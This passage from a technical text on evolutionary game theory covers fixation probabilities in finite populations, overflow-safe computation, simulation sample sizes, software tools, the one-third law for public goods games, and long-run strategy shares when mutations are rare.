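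Let $S_k$ be the sum of the mutant's payoff advantages in populations with 1 to $k$ mutants. The fixation probability is then $1/(1 + \sum_k e^{-wS_k})$, and its slope with respect to $w$ has the same sign as $P(w) = \sum_k S_k e^{-wS_k}$. The derivative of $P$ is $-\sum_k S_k^2 e^{-wS_k}$, which is never positive, so $P$ can change sign at most once, from positive to negative.

It follows that a strategy that beats the neutral benchmark of 1/N at some selection intensity also beats it at every weaker one. The converse does not hold. A mutant that beats the benchmark under weak selection (e.g. w = 0.01) may have almost no chance of fixation under strong selection (e.g. w = 1), because even a small payoff disadvantage while it is rare can then drive it extinct. In the linear game, $S_k$ = kδ has the same sign for every k, so the fixation probability cannot peak at an intermediate selection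 intensity.

### Avoiding overflow

A program that implements the formula directly recomputes each product from the beginning, evaluating N(N − 1)/2 ratios. Hindersin and colleagues point out that keeping a running product reduces this to N − 1. For N = 10,000, that means about 10,000 evaluations instead of 50 million.

Strong selection causes a different problem. In one of their examples, a two-player game with N = 20 and w = 100, a single ratio is about 10⁸⁴. Multiplying four such ratios already exceeds the largest number that ordinary double-precision arithmetic can hold, roughly 10³⁰⁸. The remedy is to add logarithms. Start with $s_0 = 0$ and compute

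$$s_k = s_{k-1} + w\left[u_D(k) - u_C(k)\right], \qquad k = 1, \dots, N-1.$$

Let m be the largest of the values $s_0, \dots, s_{N-1}$. Then

$$\ln\rho_C = -m - \ln\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} e^{s_k - m}, \qquad \ln\rho_D = \ln\rho_C + s_{N-1}.$$

Every exponent in the sum is now zero or negative, so nothing can overflow. Terms that underflow to zero are too small to matter.

This problem can occur in the linear game at moderate parameter values. With N = 2,000, n = 5, r = 3 and w = 1, $s_{N-1}$ is 802, and $e^{802}$ is out of range. A naive program returns 0 for the cooperator's fixation probability, then multiplies 0 by infinity when computing the defector's. The logarithmic version gives $\ln\rho_C$ ≈ −803.1 and $\rho_D$ ≈ 0.33.

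### Checking the result

The quickest test of a fixation probability calculation is to set w = 0, which must return exactly 1/N. For a constant ratio γ, the result must approach 1/N as γ approaches 1. The constant-fitness formula published by Wu, Traulsen and Gokhale fails this test because its exponent is N − 1 instead of N, so it tends to 1/(N − 1).

A second test is to compute $\rho_D$ separately, with the defector as the mutant, and compare $\rho_D/\rho_C$ with the product of the ratios. This finds errors in the order or range of the sum, but it may miss an error in the payoffs, since both calculations can share it. A case worked by hand is better for finding payoff errors. The most common mistake is to forget that a cooperator is not one of its own companions, and to give both types the same average number of cooperating companions. In the example with five individuals, this halves the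 payoff gap, and the program returns 0.139 instead of 0.092.

One can also solve the one-step equations directly, as a system of N − 1 linear equations in $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_{N-1}$. *Moran Process* does this for the reading group and again obtains 2/9. Each equation involves only neighbouring values, so a solver that exploits this also needs time proportional to N, although Hindersin and colleagues found it somewhat slower than the direct sum. Unlike the formula, the linear-system method also works for the Wright–Fisher process, but there every state can lead to every other, and the time to solve the system typically grows with the cube of N.

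### Checking by simulation

A simulation starts with one mutant, runs until the population is uniform, and records whether the mutant's strategy won. Most steps change nothing, so Hindersin and colleagues draw the number of idle steps at random and simulate only the changes. Each change adds a cooperator with probability $f_C/(f_C + f_D)$. The idle steps don't affect the fixation probability, so simulations that estimate only this probability can ignore them. In the example with 100 individuals, each change has a 48.9% chance of adding a cooperator, and a run lasts 44 changes on average.

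The harder question is how many runs to make. Hindersin and colleagues use Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the chance that an average strays far from its true value. If p is the current estimate, ε the largest acceptable error and α the acceptable chance of exceeding it, the simulation continues until the number of runs is greater than

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{\alpha\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

For p = 0.2, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this gives 1,600 runs. However, ε is an absolute error, and fixation probabilities are often close to 1/N. In a population of 100, a neutral mutant fixes with probability 0.01, a tenth of this ε. There is a 37% chance that none of the first 100 runs ends in fixation, and under this rule the simulation would then stop with an estimate of zero.

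Estimating a fixation probability of 0.01 to within a tenth of its value means setting ε = 0.001, for which the inequality requires 990,000 simulation runs. Hindersin and colleagues call the inequality very conservative, and the usual normal approximation gives about 66,000 runs. Users of the EGTtools software library are advised to make at least 1,000 runs, which gives a standard error of 0.003 for an estimate near 0.01.

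With w = 0.1, 1,000 runs are enough to conclude that cooperation is disadvantageous. The cooperator's true fixation probability is 0.0006, so the runs will usually contain one takeover or none, against about ten for a neutral mutant. Measuring the 0.0006 to within 10% would take about a million runs. With w = 0.01, the true probability is 0.0080, and separating it from the neutral value of 0.01 by three standard errors takes about 19,000 runs. At w = 1, simulation is useless because the probability is 10⁻¹⁹, too small for any feasible number of runs to produce a takeover.

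A simulation can also disagree with the formula when neither contains a mistake. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, simulated Moran processes for 164 strategies in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in populations of 2 to 14. The formula matched their simulations for strategies that always respond in the same way, but not for strategies that act partly at random, because it used each pair's average payoffs, whereas the simulated fitness depended on how particular matches turned out. A public goods simulation that draws fresh groups at each step and bases fitness only on those groups departs from the formula for the same reason. A simulation used to test the code should therefore use the expected payoffs.

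### Software

Hindersin and colleagues published their algorithms as pseudocode and as working code. For two strategies in the Moran process with exponential fitness, the programs compute fixation probabilities, average times to fixation, and the share of time spent in each state when mutations occur, using the direct formula, the system of equations and simulation. They advise using more than one method. They wrote the code for two-player games, but it handles the linear public goods game without any changes, because that game is equivalent to a set of donation games. The four payoffs to enter are those of a player whose companions all act alike:

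| | Against cooperators | Against defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | (r − 1)c | rc/n − c |
| Defector | rc(n − 1)/n | 0 |

For n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, these are 2, −0.4, 2.4 and 0. With N = 100 and w = 0.1, the code should return 0.00063 for a cooperator. If returns are nonlinear, the equivalence fails and the user has to replace the payoff lines with the sums over group compositions.

*EGTtools* (Fernández Domingos, Santos and Lenaerts, 2023) describes a Python library that handles group games directly and covers both the replicator equation and finite populations, with the heavy computation written in C++. Its public goods class takes the group size, cost and multiplication factor and calculates the payoffs for every possible group. The exact routines compute the fixation probability of one strategy against another under the Fermi rule, or a matrix of these probabilities for every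 pair of strategies, with residents in rows and mutants in columns.

The library can also build the full table of transitions between population states, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of strategies. A population of 100 has 101 possible states with two strategies and 176,851 with four, and according to the documentation, large cases may exhaust the computer's memory. Computing fixation probabilities avoids this problem because each one involves only two strategies.

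*DyPy* (2020), another Python library, simulates the Moran and Wright–Fisher processes and the replicator equation for games in matrix form, with any number of players and strategies. It can repeat a simulation many times, vary a parameter over a range, and include selection between groups.

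## Weak selection and the one-third law for groups

In the linear game, the replicator equation and the fixation probabilities both predict defection. The two methods can disagree when cooperators earn less than defectors while they are rare and more once they are common. Such a game has two stable states, all defectors and all cooperators, separated by an unstable equilibrium at some share x* of cooperators. Under the replicator equation, cooperation spreads only if its share starts above x*, and in a large population a single mutant always starts below it. In a finite population, the descendants of one cooperator can exceed x* by chance, after which selection favours them.

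Most lone cooperators die out long before that. A cooperator's fixation probability may still exceed the neutral 1/N, and when selection is weak, we can check this with a short formula. Weak selection means payoffs change fitness only slightly, so strategies spread mostly by chance. Hauert and McAvoy defend this assumption by arguing that any one game is a small part of what determines an individual's success. The assumption also makes the algebra much easier.

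### Expanding the fixation probability

Let δ(i) be the payoff of a cooperator minus that of a defector when i individuals cooperate, and let $S_j$ be the sum of these gaps from δ(1) to δ(j). With exponential fitness or the Fermi rule, the exact $\rho_C$ is the reciprocal of $1 + \sum_j e^{-wS_j}$, as in the previous section. For small w, each exponential is close to $1 - wS_j$. The whole sum is then about $N - w\sum_j S_j$, and its reciprocal is about $1/N + (w/N^2)\sum_j S_j$. The gap δ(i) appears in $S_i$, $S_{i+1}$ and every later sum up to $S_{N-1}$, which makes N − i times in all. Therefore

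$$\rho_C \approx \frac{1}{N} + \frac{w}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}(N-i)\,\delta(i).$$

The approximation requires every $wS_j$ to be small. Because these sums usually grow with the population, *Universality of weak selection* states the condition as $wN \ll 1$. In the linear game with N = 100, n = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, the gap is −0.424 in every mixture. At w = 0.001, the approximation and the exact formula both give 0.0098.

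The factor N − i gives more weight to the early stages, when there are few cooperators. In a population of 100, the gap counts 99 times when there is one cooperator, 50 times when there are 50, and once when there are 99. These weights are proportional to how often the population passes through each mixture. If only chance acts, a population that starts with one cooperator passes through the state with i cooperators 2(N − i)/N times on average, counting only the steps that change the number of cooperators. That is 1.98 times for one cooperator, once for 50 and 0.02 times for 99. Most cooperator lineages die out early, so the payoffs in a population full of cooperators never affect them.

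A run that starts from a single defector spends its time at the other end, so its weights are i instead of N − i:

$$\rho_D \approx \frac{1}{N} - \frac{w}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} i\,\delta(i).$$

Subtracting the two approximations gives $(w/N)\sum_i\delta(i)$, which weights every mixture equally. A strategy that does well on average but badly while rare can therefore be favoured over its rival without being advantageous, in which case both fixation probabilities are below $1/N$.

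### The conditions for groups

Let $a_k$ and $b_k$ be the payoffs of a cooperator and a defector who each face k cooperators among their n − 1 companions. In a large population with a share x of cooperators, the average gap is

$$\delta(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-1-k}\,(a_k-b_k).$$

The sum over mixtures becomes an integral of (1 − x)δ(x) from 0 to 1. Each value of k contributes

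$$\int_0^1 (1-x)\binom{n-1}{k}x^k(1-x)^{n-1-k}\,dx = \frac{n-k}{n(n+1)},$$

so that

$$\rho_C \approx \frac1N + \frac{w}{n(n+1)}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(n-k)(a_k-b_k).$$

Without the factor 1 − x, the integral is 1/n for every k. In a large population under weak selection, cooperation is therefore

- advantageous if $\sum_k (n-k)(a_k-b_k) > 0$,
- favoured over defection if $\sum_k (a_k-b_k) > 0$.

Kurokawa and Ihara (2009), in *Emergence of cooperation in public goods games*, obtained these conditions, and Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, added exact versions for a population of any size. Their version of the condition for being favoured rearranges to

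$$N\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}(a_k-b_k) > n\,(a_{n-1}-b_0).$$

The bracket on the right is the payoff of a member of an all-cooperator group minus that of a member of an all-defector group. The larger this difference, the larger the finite-size handicap, because a contribution also benefits the contributor's competitors. With exponential fitness, the inequality holds at any selection intensity. For the linear game, it reduces to the threshold r > n(N − 1)/(N − n) found earlier.

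A game with a minimum number of contributors shows the effect of the weights. Suppose each member of a group of five receives a benefit B if at least m members contribute, and nothing otherwise, and contributing costs 1. A player's contribution changes whether the group receives the benefit only if exactly m − 1 companions contribute, so $a_k - b_k$ is B − 1 for k = m − 1 and −1 for every other k. The weighted condition becomes (6 − m)B > 15.

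| Minimum number of contributors, m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B must exceed this for cooperation to be advantageous | 3 | 3.75 | 5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| B must exceed this for cooperation to be favoured | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The decisive contribution is equally valuable to the contributor in all five games. A small cluster of cooperators soon benefits if two contributors are enough, but if all five members have to contribute, the benefit arrives only once cooperators are common, and few lineages get that far. With m = 5 and B = 10, cooperation is favoured over defection, yet a lone cooperator is less likely to reach fixation than a neutral mutant.

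### Where the one third comes from

In a game between two players, the condition for being advantageous is $2(a_0-b_0) + (a_1-b_1) > 0$. If each strategy is the best reply to itself, $a_0$ is below $b_0$, $a_1$ is above $b_1$, and the two strategies earn the same at

$$x^* = \frac{b_0-a_0}{(b_0-a_0)+(a_1-b_1)}.$$

The condition requires $a_1-b_1$ to be more than twice $b_0-a_0$, or equivalently x* < 1/3. Nowak and colleagues found this one-third law in 2004. In a large population under weak selection, a lone mutant is more likely to take over than a neutral one if the frequency above which selection favours it, x*, is less than one third.

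With two players, the gap δ(x) is linear in x, so its weighted average equals its value at the weighted average of x. Weights proportional to 1 − x, for x from 0 to 1, make that average 1/3. A mutant is therefore advantageous if its strategy earns more than the resident one when a third of the population uses it. Equal weights make the average 1/2, so the condition for being favoured is that x* is below 1/2.

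The earlier result that tit-for-tat needs more than three rounds in a large population is an instance of the law, since three rounds put the barrier at exactly one third. With ten rounds the barrier is 1/17, or about 6%, and tit-for-tat is advantageous under weak selection in any population of four or more. Nowak and colleagues also found an upper limit on population size. At a fixed selection intensity, a lone tit-for-tat player's fixation probability relative to 1/N rises with population size and then falls. Helping a competitor is too great a disadvantage in very small populations, and selection against rare tit-for-tat players is too strong in very large ones, so cooperation emerges most easily in populations of intermediate size.

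In larger groups, δ(x) can be nonlinear, with up to n − 1 interior equilibria, as Gokhale and Traulsen point out. The weighted average then does not equal the gap at any fixed share of cooperators, and the condition has no general link to the position of an equilibrium. In the game with m = 3 and B = 6, for example, cooperators earn less than defectors when their share is below 21%, more between 21% and 79%, and less above 79%. Cooperation is advantageous here, but not because of the one-third law. If B falls to 5, cooperation is no longer advantageous, even though the lower equilibrium, now at 24%, is still well below a third.

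### Reciprocators in larger groups

Groups do have a simple law if the gap has a known shape. Kurokawa and Ihara derived one for a repeated public goods game between reciprocators and defectors that lasts t rounds on average. Reciprocators contribute in the first round and afterwards only if everyone else in the group contributed in the previous round. Defectors never contribute.

If a group contains even one defector, the reciprocators contribute once and then stop. Compared with a defector who has the same companions, a reciprocator loses L = c(1 − r/n), the usual net cost of one contribution. A group of n reciprocators cooperates in every round, and in each of the t − 1 rounds after the first its members earn (r − 1)c that they would otherwise miss. Call this total extra gain G = (t − 1)(r − 1)c. The gap $a_k-b_k$ is −L for every k below n − 1, and G − L for k = n − 1. All n − 1 companions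 are reciprocators with probability $x^{n-1}$, so

$$\delta(x) = -L + Gx^{n-1}, \qquad x^* = \left(\frac{L}{G}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

In the weighted sum, L appears with weight n + (n − 1) + … + 1 = n(n + 1)/2, and G with weight 1. Reciprocators are therefore advantageous if G > Ln(n + 1)/2. In terms of the equilibrium, this means

$$x^* < \left(\frac{2}{n(n+1)}\right)^{1/(n-1)}.$$

The right-hand side is 1/3 for pairs (n = 2), 0.41 for groups of three, 0.51 for groups of five and 0.64 for groups of ten. The corresponding limit for being favoured is $n^{-1/(n-1)}$, which rises from 0.5 for pairs to 0.77 for groups of ten.

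Theorists had argued that direct reciprocity, in which players return what their partners did, cannot explain cooperation in large groups. The barrier x* rises with group size, so under the replicator equation reciprocators must start at a higher frequency to spread. Kurokawa and Ihara conclude that in a finite population larger groups can, under certain conditions, make it easier for cooperation to emerge. The limit on x* rises with group size, but this does not establish their conclusion by itself, because x* rises too. The outcome depends on how r changes as the group grows.

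Suppose first that r stays at 1.5. Reciprocators are advantageous only if the game lasts on average more than 2.5 rounds for pairs, 7 for groups of three, 22 for groups of five and 94.5 for groups of ten. Larger groups clearly hurt. Now suppose instead that each contribution returns the same amount to every member however many members there are, as with a good that one person can use without leaving less for others. With c = 1, r/n = 0.6 and ten rounds, the results are as follows:

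| Group size n | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication factor r | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3 | 6 |
| Average number of rounds must exceed | 7 | 4 | 4 | 5.4 |
| Unstable equilibrium x* | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Limit on x* | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Rise in ρ_C above 1/N, divided by w | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The barrier is lowest for pairs, but a lone reciprocator gains four times as much from selection in groups of three or five as in pairs. Larger groups of reciprocators produce much more, so the few lineages that get past the barrier gain a large advantage. In groups of ten, groups made up entirely of reciprocators are rarer, which cancels part of this gain. In this example, the gain is largest in groups of four, at 0.43w.

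### Increasing and diminishing returns

Hauert and McAvoy study one-round games in which the multiplication factor itself depends on the number of contributors k:

$$r(k) = r_1 + \frac{k-1}{n-1}(r_n - r_1).$$

Returns increase if $r_n$, the factor in a group of contributors only, exceeds $r_1$, the factor for a single contributor. They diminish if $r_n$ is the smaller of the two. The public good, kr(k)c/n per head, is quadratic in k. A player who joins k contributors raises kr(k) by $r_1 + 2k(r_n-r_1)/(n-1)$, and the average k among a player's companions is (n − 1)x. The replicator equation is therefore

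$$\dot x = x(1-x)\,c\left(\frac{r_1+2x(r_n-r_1)}{n}-1\right),$$

with an interior equilibrium at

$$x^* = \frac{n-r_1}{2(r_n-r_1)}$$

whenever this value lies between 0 and 1. Hauert and McAvoy's own version of the equation has $r_1-r_n$ in place of $r_n-r_1$, but the equilibrium they report is the correct one.

For a finite population, averaging over random groups gives

$$\delta(i) = c\left\{\frac{N-n}{n(N-1)}\left[r_1 + 2(r_n-r_1)\frac{i-1}{N-2}\right]-1\right\}.$$

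The average of (i − 1)/(N − 2), weighted by N − i, is exactly 1/3 for every N. Putting it into the expansion gives a formula equivalent to Hauert and McAvoy's,

$$\rho_C \approx \frac1N + \frac{wc}{6nN}\Big[(N-n)(r_1+2r_n) - 3n(N-1)\Big],$$

and cooperation is advantageous under weak selection if

$$2r_n+r_1 > \frac{3n(N-1)}{N-n}.$$

For large N, this condition becomes $2r_n+r_1 > 3n$. With increasing returns, that is equivalent to x* < 1/3. The original one-third law holds here for groups of any size because the payoff gap is still linear in x. Cooperation is favoured over defection if $r_n > n(N-1)/(N-n)$, or x* < 1/2 in a large population.

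These conditions are stricter than stability. Write $r_1 = r-a$ and $r_n = r+a$, where a measures how fast returns increase. For r below n, a population of cooperators is stable in the replicator equation if a > (n − r)/3. Cooperation is favoured if a > n − r, and advantageous only if a > 3(n − r). In Hauert and McAvoy's main example, n = 8 and r = 5, the three thresholds are 1, 3 and 9. At a = 9 the factor for a single contributor would be −4, so a lone contribution would do harm. If no contribution does harm, a is at most 5, so cooperation in this game can be favoured but never advantageous in a large population under weak selection.

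With diminishing returns and $r_1$ above n, the interior equilibrium x* is stable, and each type does better than the other when rare. Cooperation is then advantageous if x* is above 1/3 and defection if x* is below 2/3, so both are advantageous when x* is between these values. Hauert and McAvoy attribute this case to increasing returns in the text, but their inequality, $4r_n-r_1 < 2r_n+r_1$, simplifies to $r_n < r_1$, which means diminishing returns. For example, with n = 5, N = 100, $r_1$ = 9, $r_n$ = 4 and c = 1, the stable mixture has 40% cooperators. At w = 0.01, the exact fixation probability is 0.0104 for a single cooperator and 0.0131 for a single defector, both above the neutral value of 1/N = 0.01.

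### A case computed exactly

Now let returns increase steeply, with n = 5, N = 100, c = 1, $r_1$ = 0 and $r_n$ = 9. A lone contribution is wasted, while a group of five contributors earns nine times what it puts in, a net 8 per member. The gaps $a_k-b_k$ for zero to four cooperating companions are −1, −0.1, 0.8, 1.7 and 2.6. In an infinite population the unstable equilibrium is at x* = 5/18, or 0.28, just under one third. In the population of 100, the gap is

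$$\delta(i) = 0.03525\,(i-1) - 1,$$

so cooperators earn more than defectors once there are at least 30 of them. The weak-selection condition holds, since $2r_n+r_1$ = 18 exceeds 15.6, and the expansion gives $\rho_C \approx 0.01 + 0.075w$. The exact formula gives the values in the second and third rows:

| Selection intensity w | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, weak-selection approximation | 0.01008 | 0.01075 | 0.0175 |
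| Cooperator, exact | 0.01007 | 0.01048 | 0.0057 |
| Defector, exact | 0.0094 | 0.0051 | 0.000004 |

At w = 0.001 and w = 0.01, selection helps a lone cooperator, which the replicator equation rules out. The effect is small. The exact fixation probability peaks at about 0.0105 near w = 0.015, compared with 0.01 under neutral drift, so the lone cooperator's lineage still dies out almost 99% of the time. A simulation would need about 300,000 runs to separate the peak from the neutral value by three standard errors, and about 17 million runs at w = 0.001.

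The one-third law gives the sign of an advantage that must be small wherever the law is reliable, because the expansion holds only while its correction is small compared with 1/N. Outside that range, the advantage can be large if the payoffs are extreme enough. Nowak and colleagues consider a mutant that earns b against residents who earn d among themselves, with b less than d. If the residents earn nothing from mutants, and the mutants' payoff from one another grows without limit, the fixation probability at w = 1 approaches b/(b + d), which is 0.47 for b = 0.9 and d = 1. In this limit, the lineage is certain to fix once there are two mutants. Realistic public goods games do not have such large payoffs.

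### Which update rules obey the law

Under weak selection, the details of reproduction and imitation mostly do not matter. *Universality of weak selection* covers any pairwise comparison rule in which a player switches with probability g(wΔ), where Δ is the role model's payoff minus the player's own. The first-order correction to the fixation probability equals the Fermi rule's multiplied by 2g′(0)/g(0), and the second-order correction equals the Fermi rule's multiplied by the square of that factor. Up to second order, changing the rule is therefore equivalent to rescaling w. For instance, if players are reluctant to switch even when payoffs are equal, g(0) is smaller and selection is effectively stronger. For one such rule from the literature, the effective intensity can be at most twice that of the Fermi rule.

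The Moran process gives the same first-order result for any smooth fitness function that has a positive slope at zero payoff. The second-order term also depends on the curvature of the fitness function and on the payoffs themselves, not just their differences. Exponential fitness is the exception, since its second-order term depends only on payoff differences.

The law fails if a small payoff difference has no first-order effect on imitation or fitness. If Δ in the Fermi rule is replaced by its cube, or if fitness is $1+w^3\pi^3$, the first- and second-order terms in $w$ vanish, leaving a term in $w^3$ whose sign changes at x* = 1/3 only in special games.

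Most processes studied in population genetics obey the two-player law, including the Wright–Fisher process. In large populations following these processes, lines of descent traced backwards merge two at a time, a pattern known as Kingman's coalescent. This pattern arises when no individual's offspring make up a sizeable share of the next generation. According to Wu and colleagues, the group version also holds for all these processes, a result they credit to Sabin Lessard's 2011 paper on the robustness of the multi-player law. It is therefore safer to generalize the law across forms of reproduction and imitation than across strengths of selection.

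### Stronger selection and larger populations

In the game with increasing returns, the approximation at w = 0.1 predicts a fixation probability of 0.0175. The exact value is a third of that, below the 0.01 that cooperation must exceed to be advantageous. Cooperation stops being advantageous at about w = 0.034, and at w = 1 a lone cooperator takes over about three times in 100 million. Stronger selection rewards cooperators more once there are 30 of them, but it also makes them less likely to reach that number. A strategy that is advantageous at one intensity is also advantageous at every weaker one. A strategy with no advantage under weak selection therefore has none at any intensity, but an advantage under weak selection may disappear when selection is stronger.

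The advantage disappears at weaker selection in larger populations. For N = 1,000, the same game stops favouring the lone cooperator over a neutral mutant at about w = 0.0043, an eighth of the value for N = 100. If w is held at 0.01, cooperation is advantageous only in populations of about 27 to 410. In smaller populations, a contribution helps too few groups of cooperators and too many competitors. In larger ones, the 28% barrier is too many individuals for cooperators to cross by chance. Applying the one-third law to a large population therefore requires an even smaller w, which also reduces the advantage. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* (Gokhale and Traulsen, 2014) reports that, in the strong-selection limit, evolutionary stability in a finite population coincides with evolutionary stability in an infinite one.

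The comparison between the two strategies is more robust, because $\rho_C/\rho_D = e^{72w}$ in this game, so cooperation is favoured at every intensity of selection. At w = 0.1 a lone cooperator is about 1,300 times as likely to take over as a lone defector, although both are less likely to do so than a neutral mutant. If mutations are rare, the population therefore spends nearly all its time cooperating, after a long wait for the first cooperator to take over.

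Even this result depends on the Fermi rule or exponential fitness. Wu, García and colleagues (2013), in *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, tested whether the ranking of strategies by long-run abundance stays the same as selection strengthens. With two strategies and two players, the ranking stays the same under every imitation rule. With three or more players, it always stays the same under the Fermi rule but can change under some other rules. In their three-player example, the ranking reverses under a rule based on the error function, whose curve looks almost the same as Fermi's.

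The reason is that the two rules weight the gaps differently. Under the Fermi rule, the log odds that cooperators gain rather than lose a member are exactly wδ, so each gap counts in proportion to its size. Under the error-function rule, the log odds grow roughly with the square of wδ when wδ is large, so a few large gaps can outweigh many small ones. For example, in a large population with groups of five and r = 3, the Fermi rule favours reciprocators if the game lasts more than two rounds on average. At an average of 1.9 rounds, it favours defection at every selection intensity. The error-function rule also favours defection at 1.9 rounds when selection is weak, but under strong selection it favours reciprocators, because they lose by small amounts in most mixtures and win by large amounts in the rest.

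With three strategies, rankings can change with selection intensity even in two-player games under the Fermi rule. Wu and García's group drew random payoffs for such games and found at least one change of rank in about a quarter of them, and the share rose quickly as they added strategies. They also proved that the ranking can change at an intermediate intensity even when it is the same in the weak and strong limits, so checking both limits is not enough. Their opening example is a compulsory public goods game with cooperators, defectors and punishers, who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. Punishers are the most common in the long run under weak selection, but defectors are at moderate intensities.

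## Several strategies: long-run shares when mutations are rare

When mutations keep occurring, a population never stays in one state permanently, so the quantity to predict is the stationary distribution, the long-run share of time the population spends in each state. If mutations are rare enough, a population of 100 with four strategies spends almost all its time in the four states, out of 176,851 possible ones, in which everybody plays the same strategy.

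### Jumps between uniform populations

Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, proved this for processes in which, apart from rare mutations, players adopt only strategies already in use. Suppose that everyone plays strategy i. Nothing changes until a mutant appears. When the mutation rate μ is very small, the mutant's strategy almost always dies out or takes over before the next mutant arrives. The population spends a share of its time proportional to μ in mixtures of two strategies, and a still smaller share in mixtures of three or more. Mixtures of three or more therefore do not affect the result as μ approaches zero.

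What remains is a chain of jumps between uniform populations. Let $\rho_{ij}$ be the probability that a single player of strategy j takes over a population of strategy i, so that $\rho_C$ in the earlier sections is $\rho_{DC}$. With K strategies and equally likely mutations, each new mutant plays strategy j with probability 1/(K − 1), and the chance that it moves the population from i to j is

$$\Lambda_{ij} = \frac{\rho_{ij}}{K-1}\quad (j\neq i), \qquad \Lambda_{ii} = 1-\sum_{j\neq i}\Lambda_{ij}.$$

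The long-run shares $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K$ are the numbers that add up to 1 and that one more round of jumps leaves unchanged:

$$\lambda_j = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\lambda_i\Lambda_{ij}.$$

To prove that these are the right shares, Fudenberg and Imhof look at the full process only when the population is uniform. As μ shrinks, the transitions between those moments approach the jumps in Λ, and the share of time when the population is mixed approaches zero. *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (McAvoy, 2015) gives another proof that covers a wider class of processes.

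The long-run shares do not depend on the mutation rate, because rarer mutation lengthens the population's stay at every strategy by the same factor. If some mutations are more likely than others, each $\rho_{ij}$ has to be multiplied by the relative rate of that mutation, which can change the shares. With four strategies, the calculation involves computing twelve fixation probabilities and solving four linear equations.

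With two strategies, the population leaves cooperation as often as it returns to it, so $\lambda_C\rho_D = \lambda_D\rho_C$ and

$$\lambda_C = \frac{\rho_C}{\rho_C+\rho_D}.$$

In the linear game with N = 100, n = 5, r = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1, a population of cooperators withstands about 24 defecting mutants on average before one takes over, while a population of defectors withstands about 1,600 cooperating mutants. Cooperators' long-run share is therefore 1.5%. At w = 0.01 it is 40%, because takeovers are then mostly due to chance. In the game with increasing returns from the previous section, cooperators' share is 67% at w = 0.01 and 99.9% at w = 0.1.

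### Three strategies

Suppose that strategy 2 can take over from 1, strategy 3 from 2, and strategy 1 from 3, with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and that no takeover happens in the opposite direction. Cooperators, defectors and players who stay out of the game form a similar cycle, as the next section shows. Each mutant is equally likely to play either of the two absent strategies, so the jump probabilities are half of these numbers:

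| Population now | Next: all play 1 | Next: all play 2 | Next: all play 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All play 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 |
| All play 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| All play 3 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |

In the long run the population makes each of the three jumps equally often, so $0.05\lambda_1 = 0.1\lambda_2 = 0.2\lambda_3$, and the shares are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Strategy 1 is the most common because it is the hardest to displace.

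Now suppose the probability that strategy 1 takes over from strategy 3 doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. The shares become 8/13, 4/13 and 1/13. The shares of strategies 1 and 2 grow in the same proportion, because the population leaves strategy 3 sooner and so spends a larger fraction of its time at the other two.

When takeovers can go in every direction, the shares for equal mutation rates are proportional to

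$$\begin{aligned}
\gamma_1 &= \rho_{21}\rho_{31}+\rho_{21}\rho_{32}+\rho_{31}\rho_{23},\\
\gamma_2 &= \rho_{31}\rho_{12}+\rho_{12}\rho_{32}+\rho_{32}\rho_{13},\\
\gamma_3 &= \rho_{21}\rho_{13}+\rho_{12}\rho_{23}+\rho_{13}\rho_{23}.
\end{aligned}$$

Each product represents one way for the population to reach a given strategy from both of the others. In $\gamma_1$, for example, $\rho_{21}\rho_{32}$ represents the route from 3 to 2 to 1.

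A strategy can be favoured over each of its rivals and still not be the most common. Let $\rho_{21}=0.15$, $\rho_{12}=0.1$, $\rho_{31}=0.2$ and $\rho_{13}=0.1$, so that strategy 1 is favoured over both 2 and 3. If strategy 2 takes over from 3 with probability 0.4 and 3 never takes over from 2, these formulas give shares of 44% for strategy 1, 49% for strategy 2 and 7% for strategy 3. Strategy 2 is the most common because some populations that move from strategy 1 to 3 then move on to 2. With three or more strategies, pairwise comparisons are therefore not always enough to identify the most common one.

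The long-run shares also depend on population size. Fudenberg and Imhof calculate them for a two-player game with three strategies, each the best reply to itself, in a Moran process with equal mutation rates. In a population of ten, strategies 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 72%, 6% and 22%. In a population of 50, the shares are 8%, almost 0% and 92%. Two users of strategy 3 get 4 each when they meet, compared with 1 each for two users of strategy 1, but a lone user of strategy 3 gets only 0.1. Strategy 1 does better in the small population because it is safer, while strategy 3's higher payoff matters more in the larger one.

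### Counting mistakes

Economists in the early 1990s asked the same question about players who choose their best reply instead of copying one another, and who occasionally err. If everyone in a uniform population is playing a best reply, one person's error does not shift the population, because that person returns to the best reply at the next opportunity. Every $\rho_{ij}$ is then zero, the matrix Λ contains no jumps, and Fudenberg and Imhof's theorem does not apply. The population can move to another equilibrium only if several players err at about the same time.

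If each player errs with probability ε, a change that needs k simultaneous mistakes has a probability of order $\varepsilon^k$. As ε approaches zero, the change that needs the fewest mistakes becomes far more likely than any other. Foster and Young call an equilibrium stochastically stable if the population still spends a positive share of its time there in this limit. With two equilibria, the stochastically stable one is the one that takes more mistakes to leave.

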